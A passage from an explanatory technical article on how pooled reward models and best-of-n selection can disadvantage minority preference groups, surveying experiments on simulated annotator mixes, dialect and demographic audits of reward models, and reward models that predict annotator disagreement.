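| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy falls by about 22 percentage points between 1:1 and 2:1, and by only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. This looks like the threshold in the worked example, where the result depends only on which group supplies more than half of the comparisons.

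The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how a developer could miss the problem. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons held back from the training data, which contain the groups in the same proportions as the training set. On such a test, the 1:1 reward model would score 0.686 and the 10:1 reward model 0.689, even though accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.42.

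The accuracies that Chakraborty and colleagues report for each group are all multiples of 0.004, which suggests about 250 test comparisons per group. With that many comparisons, an accuracy of 0.488 is indistinguishable from guessing and 0.452 is nearly so, but guessing would rarely produce an accuracy as low as 0.42.

### When a reward model does worse than a coin

An accuracy below one half means that, more often than not, the reward model gives the minority's preferred answer the lower score. Suppose the candidate set contains two answers like those in the test comparisons. At 10:1, best-of-n returns the answer that the minority prefers 42% of the time. Members of the minority would be better off with a random choice, which would return it 50% of the time.

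Pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine what happens with more candidates, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose that, across the base model's answers to a prompt, the pooled score and a group's own liking for the answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and the selected answer's average value to the group, in standard deviations above a typical answer, is ρ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 1.03 at n = 4 and 1.77 at n = 16.

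At 10:1, the accuracies correspond to a correlation of 0.63 for the majority and −0.25 for the minority. Selection with n = 16 would therefore give the majority an answer 1.11 standard deviations better than a typical one, at about the 87th percentile of its preferences. The minority would get an answer 0.44 standard deviations worse than typical, at about the 33rd percentile. With n = 4, the majority would gain 0.65 standard deviations and the minority would lose 0.26, and both effects grow with each additional candidate.

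At 2:1, under these assumptions, the extra computation at n = 16 leaves the minority slightly worse off, by 0.07 standard deviations, while the majority gains 1.16. With equal groups, both gain about one standard deviation. Both can gain because the groups presumably agreed about some pairs. If they had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, the reward model would have been wrong for one group whenever it was right for the other, and its accuracies for the two groups would add up to exactly 1, but at 1:1 they add up to 1.37.

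### Win rates after training

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, against the pooled reward models, again with PPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, based on each group's preferences. They repeated this for two more pairs of groups. In one pair, the majority wanted concise answers and the minority wanted very informative ones. In the other, the majority wanted friendly, humorous answers and the minority wanted unfriendly ones.

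| Majority to minority | Simple / expert | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Each cell gives the trained model's win rate against the original model, in per cent, first for the majority and then for the minority. A figure below 50 means that the group would have preferred the original model. When the groups were unequal in size, the minority's win rate fell below 50 in eight cases out of nine, and the majority's never did. Training with a separate reward model for each group, and prioritising the lower reward, produced win rates between 54.5 and 60 per cent for all six groups.

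The consistent pattern is more convincing than any single figure. If each prompt counts once, a win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points, which is more than any minority fell below 50%. The expert group did worse at 2:1 than at 10:1, which is probably chance.

These win rates don't carry over directly to best-of-n. PPO penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, so a small difference in score has a small effect, but best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. A minority whose preferred answers get a slightly lower pooled score could therefore do tolerably well after PPO and badly under best-of-n. However, PPO can also make a model give answers it would seldom have written before, while best-of-n can only choose among answers the base model generates.

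The accuracy figures carry over much better, because best-of-n uses the same scores. The main uncertainty is whether the candidates resemble the test pairs. Annotators in this experiment compared answers written to suit contrasting tastes. Sixteen answers from one base model may all be written for the same level of expertise, and the reward model's ranking would then depend on qualities such as correctness, about which the groups may agree.

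### A lower bound on what a group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result about the *alignment gap*. This gap is how much worse off a group is, by its own reward, with a model trained on the pooled reward than with one trained for that group alone. It is at least a constant times the group's distinctness times the share of the feedback that comes from everyone else, so it cannot be zero for a distinctive group, however much data the developers collect.

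The reason is easiest to see with two groups. Let η be the minority's share of the comparisons, and let each p be the probability of choosing one answer over another. The pooled probability is the average of the two groups' probabilities, weighted by size, so

$$p_{\text{minority}} - p_{\text{pooled}} = (1-\eta)\,(p_{\text{minority}} - p_{\text{majority}})$$

Suppose minority members choose a tactful answer 90 per cent of the time and majority members choose it 20 per cent of the time. If the minority supplies 30 per cent of the comparisons, the pooled figure is 41 per cent, which is 49 points from the minority's preference and 21 from the majority's. If the minority supplies only 10 per cent, the distances are 63 and 7 points. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) also proves that the pooled preference lies further from the minority's when the majority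 is larger. The rest of the proof in *MaxMin-RLHF* uses this distance to derive a minimum difference between reward models, and then a minimum loss for the trained model.

With two groups, distinctness is how far apart their preferences are. With more groups, it is how much further one group is from some second group than any third group is from that second group. Three groups that all differ equally from one another have a distinctness of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, although a pooled reward would still fail to match all three. In the last step of the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues mistakenly square the denominator of an expression but not its numerator. Squaring both gives a smaller bound, which still grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinct.

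"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because when two groups want opposite answers, no single model can be ideal for both, whatever reward it learns from. Even a model trained for the worst-off group leaves someone with a gap. The theorem also assumes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the part about reward models is more relevant to best-of-n. But that part doesn't determine what a group loses, because a pooled score can differ from a group's own score and still rank the candidates in the same order. The bound also changes gradually with group size, and rises more between 2:1 and 10:1 than between 1:1 and 2:1. The measured accuracies showed the opposite pattern, so the threshold is a better guide to selection than the theorem.

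### Simulated annotators and real ones

These experiments used GPT-4 instead of people, both to supply the preferences and to judge the results, and every member of a group followed the same instruction. Members of real groups disagree with one another, which would blur the contrast, and a real group is unlikely to want unfriendly answers to everything. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from the problem that AI simulators predict some individuals' preferences better than others', so a dataset of simulated choices can misrepresent the people who are hardest to simulate.

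How often real annotators disagree matters just as much. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three datasets, including P-SOUPS, the source of Chakraborty and colleagues' pairs of groups. In P-SOUPS, at least one of the six simulated users disagreed with the others on essentially every comparison, because its creators designed the personas to conflict. In the one dataset with human annotators, who judged summaries of Reddit posts, there was some disagreement among the five most prolific annotators on 49 per cent of comparisons.

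They define a minority user as someone whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time. The five human annotators all matched it between 81 and 87 per cent of the time. In Personal-LLM, where eight existing reward models stand in for users, the range was 33 to 93 per cent. The human figures offer only limited reassurance, since they come from five people doing one fairly narrow task. If each person's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would match it 69 per cent of the time. Still, these annotators often disagreed without any of them consistently losing, and a pooled reward does much less harm when the losers change from one prompt to the next.

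### Later measurements of reward accuracy

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) assigned each user one of five types of preference, held by 60, 25, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of users, and fitted an ordinary pooled Bradley–Terry reward model. It correctly predicted 78.8 per cent of the choices of users with the two most common types, but only 31.5 per cent for users with the three rare types, which is worse than chance. The gap was smaller on Personal-LLM, where they counted the 15 per cent of users with the least common preferences as the minority. There the model was right 87.9 per cent of the time for the majority and 56.7 per cent for the minority.

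The rare preferences were not especially hard to learn. When Zhao and colleagues took a reward model that also received information about the user and trained it further on the minority's data alone, its accuracy rose to 82.7 per cent for the rare types and fell to 49.4 per cent for the common ones. This suggests that conflict between the groups was the main cause of the low scores. But giving a reward model information about the user didn't always help. Two of the three personalised methods they tested did about as badly for the rare types as the pooled one, at 30.9 and 33.7 per cent, because the common preferences still dominated their training data.

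A group can also lose without being smaller than the others. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. A pooled reward model was right 56.2 per cent of the time for the best-served group and 41.2 and 40.3 per cent for the other two. The paper calls these groups majority and minority, but they were the same size, so size cannot explain which one won. The experiment used only 971 comparisons and a very simple reward model, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

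Separate reward models prevent a small group from being outvoted, but they don't give it more data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, varied the minority's share from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, using a separate reward model for each group and training for the worst-off group. In a film-review task, the minority's average score fell from 0.673 at 20 per cent to 0.590 at 1 per cent, compared with 0.808 when training used the minority's true preferences. In a mathematics task, where the minority liked long, step-by-step explanations, the score fell from 0.296 at 20 per cent to 0.137 at 5 per cent, then rose to 0.239 at 1 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the losses to having too few comparisons to learn the minority's reward well. They did not test a pooled reward model, so their results can't show how much separate models reduce the loss.

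### Experiments that vary n

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that varies n under a pooled reward and reports outcomes separately for a majority and a minority. The closest is in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* by Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), who used general-purpose reward models to select from increasingly large sets of candidates for each prompt. They counted shared sequences of words to measure how closely the selected text resembled what the particular user had written. With the best of four reward models, the resemblance stopped improving almost immediately as n grew. It kept improving when the researchers selected with the resemblance measure itself, so the candidate sets contained closer matches that the reward models did not select.

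This supports one part of the argument, the claim that drawing more candidates does little for an individual's tastes when a general score determines the choice. But Ma and colleagues report averages over all users, which can't show whether people with unusual tastes do worse as n grows while others do better. Shared wording is also a crude measure of what someone would like to read. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also uses best-of-n, with personalised rewards for 84 simulated users, and again reports averages.

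Developers who use rejection sampling may run several rounds of selection, retraining the model on the winners after each one. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied this loop in theory and with artificial data that formed two clusters, each favoured by a different reward. When they used only one reward for selection, the model eventually produced only the cluster which that reward favoured. Their selection rule can sometimes pick a lower-scoring candidate, so best-of-n, which always picks the top one, should speed up the collapse.

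The claim that a larger n makes a pooled reward worse for a minority is therefore inferred from evidence that pooled reward models can score a minority's preferred answers below the alternatives, and that best-of-n follows those scores more closely as n grows. Testing the claim directly would take few resources. Researchers could take the reward models from the 1:1 and 10:1 mixtures, draw 64 answers to each prompt from one base model, and have members of both groups judge the answers selected at several values of n.

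## Audits of reward models by demographic group and dialect

For the experiments with majority and minority groups, researchers trained their own reward models, mostly on simulated preferences. Developers of widely used reward models rarely publish who made the comparisons, so outsiders can't check directly whether a group was outvoted. They can still audit the finished model by comparing the scores it gives to answers associated with different groups. An audit can show that a reward model favours some opinions or dialects, but it usually can't show whether the cause was the annotators, the pretraining text, or the style of the answers.

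### Reward models and opinion surveys

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models from 2023 with questions from opinion surveys. The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center put to Americans. It includes the answers of 60 overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party. Elle gave each reward model a question together with each possible answer in turn, and converted the scores into shares that add up to one:

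$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score of answer $c$ to question $q$. Elle then compared these shares with the proportions of a group's members who chose each answer. The resulting measure, called alignment, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible mismatch:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between the two sets of shares}}{\text{largest possible distance}}$$

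averaged over all questions. For OpinionQA, the distance is how far the shares would have to move along the scale of answers to match. Suppose a question has four answers, from "very good" to "very bad", and a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If the reward model's shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the distance is one step out of a possible three, so the alignment is 0.67.

The level of alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group, but the order of the groups was similar across models. Elle measured this similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs of models was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

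The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who identified with a party other than the main ones also ranked well. Both are minorities of the American public, so the best-matched groups were not simply the largest. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly.

Part of this pattern may come from how alignment is measured. If a reward model gave all four answers in the example the same score, each answer's share would be 25 per cent. The model's alignment would be 0.83 with the group that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10, but only 0.63 with a group that splits 70, 20, 10 and 0. A reward model that barely distinguishes between answers therefore scores as better aligned with divided groups than with united ones. This would lower the rank of people with firm religious or political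 views, whichever side they were on.

Alignment also depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas best-of-n selection depends only on which answer scores highest. A more direct measure for best-of-n would be how often the highest-scoring answer is also the group's most popular one.

Elle repeated the audit with PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024. PRISM contains conversations between language models and people from many parts of the world, the participants' feedback on the answers, and traits such as each participant's age, education, religion, region and proficiency in English. Unlike most preference datasets, it lets researchers see who preferred what, although participants could only judge the answers that the models offered. Alignment with all participants taken together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. The order of the groups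 was less consistent than on OpinionQA, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 for individual traits.

Elle also tested whether describing a group in the prompt moved the scores towards that group's opinions. One version added a sentence such as "I was born as a female", and another instructed the reward model to answer as a member of the group would. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the group better without the description. In cases like the Pell Grant example, an ordinary reward model may therefore make little use of a student's mention in the prompt that their family has a low income.

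### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. They then compared the models' results on the translations with their results on the original text, which the researchers call White Mainstream English.

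All 17 reward models were less accurate on text translated into African American Language, by about 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. With only the two answers to each prompt as candidates, best-of-n would return the worse one for about four more prompts in every hundred. For one original prompt, which asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when both the prompt and the answers were translated.

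Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer remained better after translation into African American Language. They did not ask speakers of African American Language which answers they preferred, so the audit measures whether a reward model applies the same standard in both dialects, not whether it reflects their speakers' preferences.

The reward models gave lower scores to answers that software had translated into African American Language, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. The results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, most of them tweets paired with a rewrite in mainstream English. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. The software may have lowered the scores of the translated answers by producing awkward sentences. But the tweets are also an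 imperfect test, because they are unlike chatbot answers and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt.

A penalty of this kind affects which candidate wins when the candidates differ in dialect. Mire and colleagues took prompts written in African American Language and compared two versions of each answer, one in the same dialect and one in mainstream English. All 17 reward models gave the mainstream version the higher average score, with a median gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If those are standard deviations of the differences between paired scores, and the differences are normally distributed, the mainstream version would win about 71 per cent of the time. More candidates would make the effect stronger, as in the worked example. Rejection sampling would then train the model to reply in mainstream English, whichever dialect the user wrote in.

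Some speakers of African American Language may want answers in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less appropriate for its role, than one that used standard English. Favoring standard English in the answer therefore does not always go against what the user wants. The harm is clearer when the candidate in African American Language is also the more helpful one, because a penalty for dialect can then outweigh its better content.

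Reward models that compare two answers directly may show more dialect bias than those that score each answer separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models gave tweets in African American Language lower scores for positive traits, and higher scores for negative ones, than tweets in standard English. The bias was stronger when the models compared the two dialects side by side. The paper tested general language models, but a generative reward model that reads both candidates before scoring them does a similar task.

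### When a gap in average scores doesn't matter

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are fair to groups that ask different questions, using eight academic fields as the groups, including physics, economics and computer science. For each field, they collected 2,000 research papers, turned each title into a request to write an abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract as the answer. They argued that a fair reward model should give every field the same average score, since experts had written all the abstracts. None of the eight models did, and for each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

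Such a gap need not affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a physicist's two candidates score 5 and 4, while an economist's score 2 and 1. The physicist's average is three points higher, but both users get the better of their own two candidates. Adding 3 to both of the economist's scores would close the gap without changing either selection. More generally, a reward model

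$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

puts the answers to every prompt in the same order as r does, whatever number c(x) is added for each prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that this change also leaves the Bradley–Terry loss the same. Training on comparisons therefore doesn't determine c(x), and a difference between the averages for physicists and economists may have no meaning at all.

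Song and colleagues also report that better reward models were fairer. They divided the largest gap between fields by the model's average score, which gave 10 and 12 per cent for the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench and as much as 263 per cent for another. But this measure depends on the arbitrary zero point of each model's scale. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67 per cent of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces that to 9 per cent, again without changing any selection.

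Average scores matter when developers compare answers to different prompts, such as when filtering a large pool of examples by score. Song and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid that practice, but not evidence that best-of-n gives economists worse answers.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a more recent audit, gave ten reward models reasoning problems in African American Language and standard English, paired with the same correct answer. Eight had a significant average gap between the dialects, but the gaps were small and their direction varied by subject. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems, and higher for African American Language on logic and planning. In one family of models, the gap reversed when the reward model was built on an instruction-tuned version of Llama instead of the base version. The audit is good evidence against a uniform penalty for users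 who write in African American Language. But like the earlier audit, it can't show how these reward models would choose between candidates in different dialects, because only the dialect of the prompt changed.

Demir and colleagues, who did their work at Meta, found a difference that could change a selection. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for the race or gender of the person described, and had a language model answer both. A reward model from the Skywork series gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. On its own, this would be another harmless constant. But the increase was larger for answers that the language model had originally written for the white or male version. If x is that version of the prompt, x′ is the other, and y and y′ are the answers written for them, the finding is that

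$$r(x,y) - r(x',y) > r(x,y') - r(x',y')$$

which can be rearranged as

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') > r(x',y) - r(x',y')$$

The left side is y's lead over y′ under the first prompt, and the right side is its lead under the second. The reward model's comparison of the same two answers therefore depends on the race or gender in the prompt. If y leads under one prompt and trails under the other, two people who asked the same question would get different answers from the same candidate set.

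Different answers are sometimes appropriate, for example when a medical risk depends on sex, so Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic difference was relevant. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Their remedy trains the language model to make the average scores for the two prompts in a pair equal. It scores the answers to both prompts under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", which removes the effect of c(x).

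*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports a related bias in reward models for images. Scores varied with the apparent race and gender of the person pictured, and the pattern resembled real-world demographics more than differences in quality. Some versions of a picture also differed in details such as earrings or the background, which may have affected the scores. The paper warns that best-of-n selection with these models would demographically skew which images are selected.

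### Changing who gives the feedback

An audit of a finished reward model can't show how different annotators would have changed it. To test the effect of annotators, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on topics related to gender. They then fine-tuned seven language models on the ratings of different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, so the results concern the effect of feedback in general, not the scores used in best-of-n.

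Who rated the answers had a modest but consistent effect on the models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar in size. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers about 3 points less toxic than models trained on men's.

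These differences are hard to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the trained models' answers. Its scores agreed with expert judgements 85 per cent of the time, but experts may not share every group's idea of emotional awareness. Black participants had given the original chatbot answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than White participants had. The groups apparently used different standards, so a lower score from GPT-4o mini doesn't mean that Black users would find the answers less emotionally aware.

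How the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect than who gave them. Participants disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

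Keeping every rating also provided more training data, which may explain part of its advantage. But averaging, which leaves one rating per answer, did almost as well. Majority voting, which Cohere used for some of its preference data, did little better than picking one person's rating at random. The result suggests that discarding minority ratings can make a model worse even by a general standard such as toxicity, though lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves a minority well.

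### Minorities that demographic audits miss

Demographic traits may be poor predictors of who disagrees with a model. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They compared about 75,000 of these labels with the judgements of human annotators whose gender, education and, in most cases, race they knew. The models were only slightly more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, with estimated probabilities between 46 and 55 per cent. They agreed more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but less often in one of the toxicity datasets.

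Disagreement among the annotators predicted how often the models agreed with them far better than demographics did. This is partly arithmetic, because if five people split three to two over whether a comment is toxic, any label contradicts at least two of them. Brown and colleagues also tested language models as annotators, not reward models, and grouped people into broad categories such as white and non-white.

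These results do not show that pooled rewards are harmless to minorities. The two people in the example lose even if they have nothing else in common. If people with an uncommon preference are spread evenly across races, genders and levels of education, an audit by demographic group could find no gap even though the reward model ranks their preferred answers last. Such an audit could also miss the simulated minorities in the earlier experiments, who preferred expert-level or unfriendly answers.

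### Annotators, pretraining or style

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They compared the scores these models gave to many one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models scored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than the Llama-based models did, and scored words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", lower. The underlying language models had the same tendencies before they became reward models.

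To rule out differences in the annotators, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but never closed. In another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons made the gap small, but the Gemma and Llama models still differed from reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Two developers could therefore train on the same preference data and still get different answers from best-of-n because they started from different language models. However, these tests used only one-word answers, and the bias may be weaker in full responses, which differ in many other ways.

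Pretraining may also explain some of the dialect results. For *The Dialect Tax*, Elle tested nine base language models that had not been trained on human preferences. All nine predicted text in African American Language less well than the same content in standard English. A reward model built on such a model might score dialect features as mistakes, even if no annotator objected to them.

Mire and colleagues suggest another partial explanation, that preference datasets contain little African American Language. The problem would then be missing data rather than a majority outvoting a minority, because annotators can't vote against answers they never see. An aversion to unusual spelling or grammar could have the same effect. The mixed results on human-written text also make it hard to separate a bias against the dialect from a reaction to awkward machine translation.

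None of these audits traces a bias in a widely used reward model to a majority of its annotators, which would require records of who made each training comparison. The seven models in Elle's survey audit often matched small groups well, which counts against a simple majority explanation. The best evidence that majorities can cause such biases comes from the experiments that varied the mix of simulated annotators. Ali and colleagues found that real groups' feedback can change a model's behaviour, but their groups were equal in size, so they did not test what happens when one outnumbers another.

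Recruiting more annotators from a minority group would help correct a bias that arose because the majority outvoted that group. It would do less about a bias from pretraining, which took around 100,000 comparisons to reduce in Christian and colleagues' experiments. If the problem is that the training data contains almost no African American Language, new annotators who speak it would need to compare answers written in it, not just more answers in mainstream English.

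## Studies of what a single winner discards

An answer can lose a best-of-n selection because people dislike it or because they like another answer slightly more, and the scores don't show which. In the example about the colleague, the answer about a quiet word with the manager came a close second. Only the gap between Bradley–Terry scores is meaningful, so people might be happy with both of the top answers or with neither.

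The comparisons behind the scores have the same limitation, because an annotator's choice between two good answers leaves the same kind of record as a choice between two bad ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) similarly notes that when raters find more than one option reasonable, making them pick one captures less information than letting them mark all that apply.

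### Answers that most people accepted

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people directly which answers were acceptable. They took topics such as language, religion and employment from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and turned them into 107 prompts. Three language models each wrote one answer to every prompt. For each prompt, three of the study's 20 Malaysian participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. They could accept all three answers or none.

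For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, so keeping only the most widely accepted answer would discard another that also had two-thirds support. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three people accepted an answer that gave practical advice, but two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

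| Answer | Prompts it won | Prompts where at least two people accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

Answer A appears well ahead when only winners count, but its lead disappears when all the supported answers count. A won only 21 more prompts than B, and in 44 prompts two or more answers tied for the most acceptances. Chua and colleagues don't specify how they broke these ties. If they picked the first of the tied answers, that could account for some or all of A's lead.

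The 79 per cent is also less surprising than it sounds, because participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65 per cent. Suppose that every judgement had been an independent random draw with that chance p of acceptance. The chance q that at least two of three people accept a given answer, and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers pass that test, would be

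$$q = p^2(3-2p) \approx 0.72, \qquad q^2(3-2q) \approx 0.80$$

People who accept most of what they read would therefore produce about the same main result. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the losing answers had merit.

In the same data, three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts, giving 321 cases of one person judging one prompt. The person accepted the winning answer in 286 cases (89 per cent) and rejected all three answers in 6. In the other 29 cases (9 per cent), the person rejected the winner but would have accepted another answer. This is the study's closest measure of a losing minority, but it is probably too low for other users, because these judges also took part in choosing the winner.

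The study therefore mostly measures the loss of acceptable answers, not the loss of answers that only a minority wanted. It is small and uses deliberately contentious prompts. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the study doesn't show which answers one would have scored highest. But it suggests that a system could often vary its answers with little downside, for example by randomising among the acceptable ones.

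Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example, a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be right, depending on which event the user means, but a system that keeps one answer may only ever give one of them. This is an easy case because a single answer could explain both dates, whereas a single answer can't be both 50 and 350 words long.

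Accepting an answer is also different from being satisfied with it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a way to measure the difference. Its 7,434 participants each rated four AI answers about political issues, and the researchers converted the ratings to approval scores between 0 and 1. They could then calculate how far approval fell on each side of an issue when a balanced answer replaced one that favoured that side's view. A small drop would mean that people on that side approve of a balanced winner almost as much as an answer that favours their view.

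### Contested prompts get ordinary margins

If reward models gave close scores to answers that divide people, a developer could at least tell which selections were contested. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared or rated each pair of answers. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were contested.

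Most of the sampled disagreements were about taste or interpretation. Length played a part in 38 per cent of them in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 and 53 words. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 per cent in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, because some annotators missed them or minded them less.

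Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choice for each pair. The table shows the average probability these models assigned to a win for the answer they scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.798 | 0.722 |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.731 |
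| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 |

On MultiPref, the reward model's probabilities were slightly further from one half for contested pairs than for pairs people agreed on. The groups have only 69 to 298 pairs, so these small differences may be due to chance. But if the model reflected how people were split, its probabilities for contested pairs should have been much closer to one half.

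Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's lowered the MultiPref probabilities to 0.669 for pairs with agreement and 0.663 for contested ones, so the reward model became less decisive about both but still barely distinguished them. A near-even split among annotators produces a small reward gap only if the model fits that pair well, and in practice the model has to estimate the gap for new answers from similar ones. It might learn that longer answers usually win, for example, without learning which prompts make people disagree about length.

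These results weaken the case for returning the runner-up when the lead is small, because that rule would treat contested and uncontested prompts much the same.

Using a language model as the judge didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge picked a winner, rather than declaring a tie, in 73.8 per cent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1 per cent of pairs with agreement. They also examined the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with a language-model judge. In six cases, one of the competing models responded to an ambiguous prompt by asking the user to clarify, and that response lost five times. If such a judge chose among candidates, it might rarely select a response that asks for clarification.

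### Reward models that predict disagreement

To detect contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts two numbers for each answer, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores that different people would give it. They trained it on every annotator's judgement, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. For a pair of answers A and B, they then calculated

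$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where λ is a constant tuned on separate data. A low value means that the two means are close compared with the spread of opinion, so people are likely to disagree about which answer is better.

AUROC shows how well this measure separates strongly contested pairs from the rest. It is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC was 0.458 for the gap between ordinary Bradley–Terry scores and 0.615 for the new measure. The new reward model predicted which answer annotators preferred as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model did. On HelpSteer2, the best method predicted the full distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 and reached 0.648. These are real improvements, but even the best method would put a contested and an uncontested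 pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

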